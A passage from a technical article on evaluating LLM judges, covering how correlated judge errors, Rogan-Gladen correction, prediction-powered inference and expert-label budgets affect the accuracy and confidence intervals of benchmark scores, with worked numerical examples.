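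Ameur and colleagues simulated this problem with three judges. When the judges' errors were independent, the estimated success rate was off by 0.85 percentage points on average. This gap rose to 3.4 points as the judges' errors became more dependent. An estimate that also used human labels for a random 10% of items stayed within about one point on average.

Real judges seem to share errors. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of public data on web agents, which found substantial dependence among three judges, two of which shared an underlying model. Evaluators can allow for shared errors by reporting a range. In one simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5%, the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2%, and the range was 41% to 60%. But evaluators can't determine how wide the range should be from the judges' verdicts alone, so they need outside evidence such as human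 labels.

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't answer the objection that some questions have no single right answer either, because it assumes that every item has one. If six graders define "toxic" broadly and four define it narrowly, the method will probably treat the broad definition as correct and the other four graders as inaccurate.

### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement alone supports a weaker conclusion, which doesn't depend on independent errors. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, starts from the fact that when two graders disagree about an item, at most one of them is right. If they disagree about every item, their accuracies add up to at most 100%, so they can't both be above 50%. The same reasoning gives a limit for any amount of disagreement:

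average accuracy of the two graders ≤ 1 − (share of items on which they disagree) ÷ 2

In Keeman and Keeman's study, Claude gave 30.8% of the relevant messages a failing grade for crisis handling, and Gemini failed 9.7%. If both graded the same messages, they disagreed on at least 21.1% of them. Only one grader can be right about each of those messages, so their average accuracy was at most about 89%, whatever the right verdicts were.

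Corrada-Emmanuel's main example is mistaken, however. It uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's authors, with three possible verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes from the counts that the two graders can't both be more than 50% accurate on every verdict. But if the authors' verdicts are the answer key, the authors score 100% and GPT-4 scores 75%, 56% and 100% on the three verdicts. The graders' verdicts would have to conflict more than this before the method could prove anything.

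A bad grader is not the only possible cause of an alarm. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, the test itself may have no valid answer key. An evaluator who finds heavy disagreement should read some of the disputed items before replacing a judge.

### Error rates for contested questions

Evaluators can still report a meaningful error rate if they say whose verdict the judge is supposed to predict. "Helpful" may have no single meaning, but there is a right answer to whether at least two of three named specialists, following published guidelines, would call a reply helpful. Sensitivity and specificity then measure how well the judge predicts the panel's verdict. These figures apply only to that panel and those guidelines, so someone who would have chosen different experts can reasonably reject the figures.

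Clearer guidelines can also give some contested items a single right answer. If raters must mark a comment as toxic whenever any reasonable reading of it is toxic, the correct label for a comment with one toxic and one harmless reading is "toxic." Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying tasks this way where possible, and collecting response sets where it isn't.

Publishing how many experts gave each answer helps readers who would use a cutoff other than a simple majority. A majority vote produces the same label from a 5–4 split as from a 9–0 one, but a judge that disagrees with the label agrees with four experts in the first case and none in the second. With the full counts, readers can treat these cases differently.

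Another option is to calculate error rates only for items on which the experts agree. Suppose they agree on 800 of 1,000 replies, calling 600 good and 200 bad, and split on the other 200. The judge's error rate on those 800 is well defined. But the true share of good replies among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how one counts the contested replies, and a more accurate judge can't narrow that range.

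Evaluators who exclude contested items from a judge's error rate need to publish how many they excluded. Otherwise, they could improve the judge's apparent accuracy by excluding the items it gets wrong. They should also decide which items are contested before looking at the judge's verdicts. Even then, the items that experts agree on are probably easier than the rest, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence that the judge handles difficult cases well.

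Some faults count as errors even on contested items. For example, Norman and colleagues found that two judges preferred answers in one position. No reasonable definition of quality depends on which answer comes first, so evaluators can measure this fault without asking an expert which answer is better.

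## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An evaluator can use a judge's error rates to correct a benchmark score, whereas a court can use an error rate only to decide how much weight a forensic match deserves. The score is an average over many answers, so the judge's mistakes shift it by a predictable amount. Someone who knows how often the judge passes wrong answers and fails correct ones can calculate that shift and remove it. This works well with a good judge, but if the judge is barely better than chance, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one.

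### The size and direction of the bias

This is the formula for the raw score from the first section:

raw score = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the true accuracy from both sides gives the bias, which is how far the raw score will be from the truth on average. It simplifies to

bias = (false positive rate + false negative rate) × (break-even point − true accuracy)

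The false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity. The break-even point is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates.

The judge in the first worked example has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, so its break-even point is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. At a true accuracy of 90%, the raw score is too low by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.75) = 0.06, or six percentage points. Below the break-even point, the raw score is too high because weaker models give more wrong answers that the judge can pass by mistake and fewer correct answers that it can fail by mistake.

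The break-even point depends on the ratio of the two error rates. The strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* wrongly passed about 3% of wrong answers and wrongly failed about 15% of correct ones, so it breaks even at about 17% accuracy. Nearly any model worth testing is more accurate than that, so its score will be too low. A lenient judge with the two rates swapped would break even at about 83% and give most models too high a score.

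### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for the true accuracy gives

corrected score = (raw score − false positive rate) ÷ Youden's J

For a raw score of 60%, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 50%. Subtracting 0.30 removes the score a model would get if all its answers were wrong. The grader's errors also shrink the differences between models, and dividing by 0.60 restores them.

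The formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the adjustment now named after them.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the correction with a rapid HIV test. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share of participants with HIV to 2.4%.

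That result depends heavily on a single person. If two of the 32 uninfected people had tested positive instead of one, the false positive rate would have been 6.3%, which is more than the share of participants who tested positive, and the corrected figure would have been below zero. An impossible result like this means the raw score and the error rates are inconsistent. Edwards and colleagues warn that the error rates may not apply to the people in the main study. Small samples can also produce a negative result by chance.

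AI researchers have run into the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. On Amazon's catalogue, the corrected scores ranged from 44.4% to 65.4%. Only three of the labelled titles were missing from MovieLens, a film catalogue, so the measured specificity there could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three of the four corrected scores for MovieLens were below zero.

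The people who labelled the titles could also see the judge's verdict, which the paper says biases their labels towards agreeing with it. If it did, the measured error rates are too low and the correction is too small.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, had more labels. Its judge, which decided whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs and set any negative estimate to zero. That is sensible for a final figure, but evaluators should also publish the negative value, because it may be a sign that the error rates are wrong.

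### A confidence interval for the corrected score

A corrected score needs a wider interval than a raw one, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues use this formula, which Edwards and colleagues credit to Rogan and Gladen's original paper:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the raw score on n graded answers, and θ is the corrected score. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ answers labelled wrong, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ answers labelled correct.

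The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from uncertainty about the specificity and shrinks as θ rises, because a model that gets nearly everything right produces few wrong answers for the judge to pass. The third comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity and matters most for accurate models. Dividing by J² is necessary because the correction magnifies the raw score's errors along with its differences.

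Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers, and evaluators have measured its sensitivity of 0.9 on 100 correct answers and its specificity of 0.7 on 100 wrong ones. The three terms are:

- graded answers: 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000240
- specificity: 0.50² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 = 0.000525
- sensitivity: 0.50² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100 = 0.000225

They add up to 0.00099, and dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.052, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The corrected score is therefore 0.50, plus or minus about 0.10. The usual interval around the raw score, 0.57 to 0.63, is less than a third as wide and does not contain the true score.

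About three quarters of this variance comes from the 200 labels. Even if the judge graded a million more answers, the margin would fall only from about 0.10 to 0.09. In the HIV example, the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 10%, and about four fifths of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected people.

This calculation leaves out a small-sample adjustment. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, and do the same for specificity. They also make a similar change to the raw score and shift the centre of the interval slightly. These adjustments barely change the result in the worked example,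 where the interval becomes 0.39 to 0.60.

The adjustment matters much more with few labels. If a judge rejects all ten wrong answers in a calibration set, its measured specificity is 1, and the plain formula treats that estimate as certain. The adjustment lowers the estimate to 11/12 and widens the interval.

Evaluators can also get an interval by simulation. In the AI reviewer study, researchers drew 82 papers at random from their 82, with repeats allowed, and drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the range plausible given their labels. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the middle 95% of the corrected results. Resampling whole papers also accounts for any similarity between pairs from the same paper.

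### How well the correction works

The corrected interval, using 200 labels, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time in the simulations where Lee and colleagues found that the usual interval almost always missed it.

Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They took six older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and treated people's votes as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the pairs to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to estimate a model's win rate.

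The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, so a model with an estimated win rate of 50% might win from about 40% to 60% of the time. Intervals that wide can separate GPT-4 from LLaMA-13B but are little help in comparing two models of similar quality. The trials also favoured the correction, because the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from the same random split.

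The same method works for judges that choose among several grades, but it needs a table showing, for each correct grade, how often the judge gives every possible grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that overused the middle of a six-point scale for papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that grade to about 312. The corrected estimate was closer, at about 265, but less stable, with a standard error of 11.8 papers instead of 2.4, because the 200 labels were spread across six grades.

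*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass/fail test for when an evaluator only needs to know whether a model fails too often to release. The test converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the rate at which the judge would flag a model that fails exactly that often. It then lowers this cutoff to allow for uncertainty, so that an unsafe model has only a small chance of passing, such as 5%.

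Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable responses. It would then flag 13.5% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. If evaluators measured the judge's error rates on 50 failures and 150 acceptable responses, and the judge then graded 10,000 more, the formula would lower the cutoff to about 10.7%. A model would need a true failure rate of about 6.7% to have an even chance of passing. If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model with a true failure rate of about 9.3% would have the same chance. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the oracle gap, and they found it in all the practical methods they compared.

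### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score without using sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades everything, and experts also label a random sample. The evaluator measures how far the judge's average verdict is from the experts' average on that sample, and adjusts the overall score by that amount:

corrected score = judge's score on all items + average of (expert label − judge's verdict) on labelled items

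Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Suppose experts find that 100 of 200 randomly chosen answers are correct, and the judge passes 90 of those and 30 of the wrong ones. The judge's pass rate is then 60%, which is ten points too high. If it passes 60% of another 1,000 answers, subtracting those ten points gives a corrected score of 50%.

PPI gives the same estimate here as Rogan and Gladen's method, but its margin is smaller, at about 0.07 instead of 0.10. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples PPI's margin is always smaller unless the judge is perfect. PPI never divides by J, so it doesn't magnify the errors in its inputs.

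A tuned version, PPI++, does better still. It starts with the experts' average and adds only part of what the judge's verdicts suggest:

corrected score = experts' average + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled items − judge's score on labelled items)

With λ at 0, the evaluator uses only the experts' labels, and with λ at 1, the method is plain PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. In the example it is about 0.52, which cuts the margin to just under 0.06.

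Chen and colleagues also describe an estimator that shows why a partial weight works best. Of the 120 labelled answers that the judge passed, 90 were correct, so a passed answer has a 75% chance of being correct. Of the 80 that it failed, ten were correct, so a failed answer has a 12.5% chance. Replacing each verdict on the 1,000 new answers with its probability and averaging gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 50%. Changing a verdict from fail to pass raises the estimated number of correct answers by only 0.625 here, because the judge is often wrong. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, this estimator is as precise as the tuned version, and that no standard method is more precise without further assumptions.

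Their simulations used 2,000 items, with labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The intervals from the two best methods were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best ones.

Chen and colleagues then used newer Chatbot Arena votes, in which Claude Opus 4 competed against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. With labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair of models, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

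| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Tuned PPI and equivalents | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate because they covered almost every possible win rate. The tuned intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should, but were still too wide to show which model people preferred, because Claude's true win rates were close to 50% (52.3%, 49.6% and 45.1%). For some combinations of judge and models, the usual interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate. It nearly always did when GPT-5.2 judged Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

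### What has to stay the same

PPI's advantage over the Rogan-Gladen correction in these results depends on where the labels come from. Every correction assumes that a quantity measured on the labelled items also holds for the rest, but the quantity differs between methods.

Suppose evaluators test the judge on a labelled set in which 75% of the answers are correct, then use it to grade a harder test in which only 50% are. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7 on both sets, so it passes 75% of the labelled answers and 60% of the new ones. Without further adjustment, the methods give these results:

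| Method | What it assumes is the same in both sets | Estimate (truth: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, but it assumes the judge's errors cancel | 0.60 |
| Expert labels alone | Share of correct answers | 0.75 |
| Plain PPI | Judge's average error | 0.60 |
| Tuned PPI | How often a pass is right, and how often a fail is | About 0.67 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 |

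This judge's break-even point is 75%, so its average error on the labelled set is zero and plain PPI changes nothing here. Tuned PPI does worse because it relies more on the experts' average from the easier set. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated labelled sets with true accuracies from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout.

However, the simulation held the judge's error rates fixed. A harder test may also contain more convincing wrong answers, which would lower the judge's specificity and make the Rogan-Gladen correction wrong too. Lee and colleagues mention that answer length, style and prompt type could change a judge's error rates from one dataset to another.

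Chen and colleagues leave such differences to future work and assume that evaluators choose the labelled items at random from the test. Evaluators who can choose items this way should use the tuned method, because random selection makes its assumption true. The Rogan-Gladen correction is for evaluators who have to reuse labels from elsewhere.

Adapting PPI to reused labels has the same trade-off. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that when evaluators use labels from one model's answers to correct another model's score, the result is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J. At that value, the tuned method becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula and is just as imprecise.

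### Judges that are barely better than chance

If J is zero, the raw score carries no information and the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by zero. As J approaches zero, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the corrected score. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. It assumes that the judge grades 1,000 answers, that half of all answers are correct, and that experts label another 200 answers, of which 100 are correct and 100 are wrong.

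| Youden's J | Rogan-Gladen | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 |
| 0.6 | ±0.11 | ±0.06 |
| 0.4 | ±0.18 | ±0.06 |
| 0.2 | ±0.37 | ±0.07 |
| 0.1 | ±0.76 | ±0.07 |

At a J of 0.1, the Rogan-Gladen interval covers every possible score. The tuned method's margin of error never exceeds about ±0.07, the margin from using the 200 labels alone, because the method gives a poor judge almost no weight.

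A corrected score can also be worse than the raw one. Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6 and the true accuracy is 60%. The raw score will be about 52%, eight points too low. With the same numbers of answers and labels as in the table, the corrected score is right on average but has a standard error of about 19 points, so in any one evaluation it will probably be further from the true accuracy than the raw score is. Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw score, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recounts.

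The same paper gives two real examples from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large read the reasoning of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with the final answer removed, and judged whether that reasoning led to the correct choice. The correct answers came from the answer key, and a random third of the questions was the calibration set. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Subject | Judge's J | True accuracy | Raw score | Rogan-Gladen | Tuned PPI |
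|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 | 77% | 70% | 58% (0–100%) | 81% (76–86%) |
| Law | 0.14 | 33% | 72% | 2% (0–38%) | 37% (32–42%) |

In biology, the Rogan-Gladen correction moved the score away from the truth. In law, the raw score was 39 points too high and the corrected score was 31 points too low. A low J therefore doesn't justify going back to the raw score, which can also be very wrong. Tuned PPI did well in both subjects, but mainly because it relied on the answer key, with little contribution from Mistral Large.

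### When only bounds on the error rates are known

An evaluator may be confident that a judge catches at least 90% of correct answers without knowing the exact figure. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what such minimums imply. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, then

(raw score + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ true accuracy ≤ raw score ÷ a

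The lower limit assumes that the judge passes every correct answer and as many wrong ones as b allows. The upper limit assumes that it passes no wrong answers and misses as many correct ones as a allows. With a raw score of 60% and minimums of a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the true accuracy is between 43% and 67%. Grading more answers won't narrow this range, and sampling error widens it further.

Without any minimums, the range is 0 to 100%, even if many models grade every answer several times. The models might all pass correct and wrong answers equally often and agree because they share biases, and the verdicts alone can't rule this out.

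Evaluators can also combine labels with bounds on the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled set to find plausible ranges for those rates. It then estimates the true failure rate as the value that best explains all the labels and verdicts while keeping the error rates within those ranges. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. Handling cases separately according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as 30%.

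Wrong bounds also bias the corrected score. Shen and colleagues show that if evaluators fix the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however much data they collect. The effect of a mistake about each rate depends on how common failures are. If 5% of responses are failures, a small mistake about the false positive rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake about the sensitivity.

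The safety grader from the first section shows how much this matters for rare behaviour. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, and it flagged 5.9% of transcripts when 1% contained misbehaviour. A reader who knows both rates exactly can recover the 1%, but one who knows only that each is at least 95% can narrow the true rate to between 0.9% and 6.2%. Even an error of half a percentage point in the specificity estimate would move the corrected rate to about 0.4% or 1.5%, depending on the direction of the error. Estimating specificity that precisely would take about 7,300 labelled transcripts without misbehaviour.

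## How many expert labels are needed, and when an LLM judge saves any

The corrections described above all need expert labels. An evaluator who has those labels could skip the judge and report the share of labelled answers the experts marked correct. A judge is worth adding only if it makes that score more precise, or gives the same precision with fewer labels.

Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen answers from a model that is right half the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, as before, and grades so many more answers that the sampling error in its raw score can be ignored. The last column shows how many labels the experts would need to reach the same margin of error without a judge.

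| Method | Variance | 95% margin | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.25 ÷ 200 = 0.00125 | ±0.07 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.00075 ÷ 0.36 = 0.00208 | ±0.09 | 120 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.00125 × 0.625 = 0.00078 | ±0.055 | 320 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worst, even with unlimited judged answers. It divides by J, and it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. The share of labelled answers that were correct, about 100 of 200, is already a reasonable estimate of the model's accuracy, but the correction doesn't use it.

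With unlimited judged answers, tuned PPI is effectively a weighted average of the other two estimates, with 62.5% of the weight on the experts' count. The errors in those two estimates are unrelated, because a sample that happens to contain too many correct answers is no more likely to contain answers the judge grades badly. The combined estimate is therefore worth 200 + 120 = 320 expert labels.

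Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of using expert labels to justify using a judge and then leaving them out of the final score. In this example, leaving the labels out and reporting a Rogan-Gladen score would give a less precise result than the experts' count alone.

The value of a judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' labels. It is 0 if the verdicts carry no information and 1 if they always match the labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

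ρ² = J² × true accuracy × (1 − true accuracy) ÷ [raw score × (1 − raw score)]

which is 0.36 × 0.25 ÷ 0.24, or 0.375, in the example. With unlimited judged answers, tuned PPI multiplies the value of each label by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), here 1.6. To match 200 expert labels, an evaluator would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.375), or 125.

Kim gives the example of a better judge, with a ρ² of 0.7. If it grades 2,000 answers, 65 expert labels are as good as 200 without it. Even if it grades more answers, matching those 200 labels still takes at least 60. When half the answers are correct, a judge needs to be right about 92% of the time to reach a ρ² of 0.7. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4 as a rule of thumb and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

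A high ρ² is much harder to reach when the behaviour is rare. The safety grader from the first section had 95% sensitivity and specificity, but with misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, its ρ² is 0.14. Even with unlimited verdicts from it, 100 expert labels would give only as much precision as 117 without the grader.

### When a corrected judge beats experts alone

Evaluators who reuse old labels often have to rely on the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which this correction does better than a fresh set of expert labels, assuming a large random set of labels and unlimited judged answers. Their condition is equivalent to ρ² above 0.5. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854. At that threshold, the two methods tie if the model is right exactly half the time, and expert labels do better otherwise. With both at 0.9, the corrected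 judge does better if the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues then tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena votes between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, though the stronger judges came closer. This may be partly because the benchmark treats each voter's preference as the correct answer. On MT-Bench, two people agreed only 81% of the time even when ties were excluded, so a second person might not have met the condition either.

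GPT-4.1-mini was one of the seven judges that failed to meet the condition on Chatbot Arena, but it met the condition on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers, when it judged GPT-4's win rate. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, so evaluators can't tell whether a judge will save them any labels just from knowing which model it is.

The number of labels also affects whether corrected scores rank models correctly. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena using 100 random splits of the data. With 10% of the votes as labels, correcting Gemini 3 Flash's scores raised the share of fully correct rankings from 0% to 37%. Correcting GPT-4.1's scores lowered it from 86% to 46%, because the raw ranking was already good and the correction added noise. With 40% of the votes as labels, correcting GPT-4.1's scores raised the share from 61%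 to 75%.

A similar condition applies to the pass/fail test from Feng and colleagues. For example, the limit might be 10% failures, and the judge might flag 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable responses. If the expert labels are a large random sample, the judge then helps only when the model's true failure rate is between about 8% and 10%. Below that range, the expert labels alone are more likely to show that the model meets the limit. Feng and colleagues found that tests based on PPI usually did better than theirs.

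### A limit for judges no better than the model

Evaluators often want to test a new model that is better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can then save at most half of the expert labels. They showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model answers correctly, and that no unbiased method can get more from a random sample of labels than tuned PPI does.

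Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of them. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. Three such judges show how much its usefulness can vary:

| How the judge errs | ρ² | Value of 200 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong answer but fails as many correct ones | 0.44 | 360 |
| Makes equal numbers of both mistakes | 0.20 | About 250 |
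| Passes everything | No information | 200 |

At best, half of the answers that the judge fails are actually wrong. All three judges would have the same published agreement rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction can beat expert labels alone only when ρ² is above 0.5, which rules out every judge covered by the theorem.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, and a method that ignores the content of the questions. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. They also showed that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each expert label as useful as up to four labels without the judge.

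The comparison is between the judge's agreement rate and the model's score on the same test, not their general abilities. In the 200-label example, the judge agrees with the experts 80% of the time and the model scores 50%, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. The judge still saves less than half of the labels, because the absence of that limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving.

Dorner and colleagues found the same in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used judges' answers in place of the answer key. The best possible value of a label stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the value slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for Claude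 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

The possible gain was even smaller for the more recent Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed. Their judges' error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.02 to 0.22, so adding unlimited judge verdicts would have helped no more than collecting 1.3 times as many human votes.

### Ways around the limit

Judging can be much easier than answering, for instance when the judge has a reference solution that the model being evaluated doesn't. The judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the model, even if the model is more capable overall. Dorner and colleagues note that a specialised judge could also make far fewer mistakes on tasks with plenty of training data.

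Evaluators can also ask experts to label more of the items that the judge is more likely to get wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each item a probability of expert review that rises with the judge's expected error. The method gives more weight to labels that were less likely to be chosen, so the score stays unbiased. This can save many labels when the expected error varies greatly between items. But evaluators have to predict where the judge will fail, and they have few labels to learn from at the start.

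Simpler versions of this idea save less. Kim considers 1,000 answers in two equal groups, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 expert labels, an evaluator needs 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. In Kim's other examples, the saving was at most 12.9%.

Reliable outside knowledge about the judge's errors, such as the plausible ranges that Shen and colleagues use, can help as well.

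### Planning the labels

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 in one example, where the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The raw score in that example is 30%, which is what this judge would give a model with no correct answers, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even with this cutoff, their formula gives about 360 labels if half of the labelled answers are correct, and about 240 if four fifths are wrong.

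A model that is right half the time needs more. For an interval 0.1 wide, with unlimited judged answers, the numbers are:

| Method | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, half correct and half wrong | 640 |
| Experts alone | 385 |
| Tuned PPI | 240 |

For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then dividing the rest of the budget by this rule:

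wrong answers ÷ correct answers = (1 ÷ raw score − 1) × √(false positive rate ÷ false negative rate)

If the model is right 90% of the time, this judge's raw score is 84%, and the rule divides 200 labels into about 150 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. That gives a margin of ±0.075, compared with ±0.09 for an equal split. A random sample would contain about 180 correct answers and 20 wrong ones and do just as well, so evaluators gain nothing here by balancing the set. A random sample also lets them use tuned PPI.

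Evaluators need a different sample to show that a judge rarely passes wrong answers. By the method behind PCAST's upper bounds, they can show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1% if the judge rejects all 299 wrong answers in a sample. If it passes one, the sample must contain 473. A judge whose actual false positive rate is 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299, so evaluators should plan for a larger sample.

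These numbers are counts of wrong answers only. If a model is right 95% of the time, experts would have to label about 6,000 of its answers to find 299 wrong ones. Evaluators can write wrong answers themselves, which is much cheaper, but a judge may catch those more easily than a model's own mistakes.

### When expert time is scarce

Validating an LLM judge is least practical in fields such as medicine, where expert review is slow and expensive. Evaluators in those fields also have the most reason to want a judge. In *GDPval*, professionals spent over an hour on each comparison, so 200 labels at that pace would take more than 200 hours.

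When each label takes an expert more than an hour, even a modest saving matters. If an LLM judge makes 200 expert labels as informative as 320, it saves more than 120 hours of expert work. But judges may be least accurate on specialist work, which would shrink the saving.

The judge's cost can matter too. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best share of items for experts to label when using a method close to plain PPI. If a verdict from the judge in the 200-label example costs a hundredth as much as an expert's, experts should label one answer in five, and the evaluation would cost about 12% less than using experts alone. For a model that is right 90% of the time, by their formula, experts should label every answer if the judge is wrong on more than about 9% of them.

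Evaluators could label 200 answers once and use those labels for ten models, which would cost far less than labelling 200 answers for each model. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the same correction for the judge's errors may not work equally well for every model.

Validation is worth doing even when a small budget makes it less precise. With 50 random labels, the margin of error is about ±0.14 for a model that is right half the time, or ±0.11 with tuned PPI and this judge. That is too wide to rank similar models, but 50 labels would still reveal a raw score that is 30 points too high.

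## Whether an error rate measured on one system holds for another

Evaluators can safely reuse one set of expert labels for several models only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. Its errors must depend only on whether an answer is right, which Lee and colleagues assumed when they showed that the Rogan-Gladen correction works with reused labels. One model can be right more often than another, but the judge must not treat two right answers, or two wrong ones, differently because of which model wrote them or how they are written.

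A judge that compares a final number with an answer key comes close to meeting this condition. If fluent explanations can persuade a judge, it will pass more wrong answers from a fluent model than from a less fluent one, so it does not meet the condition.

### A comparison that came out backwards

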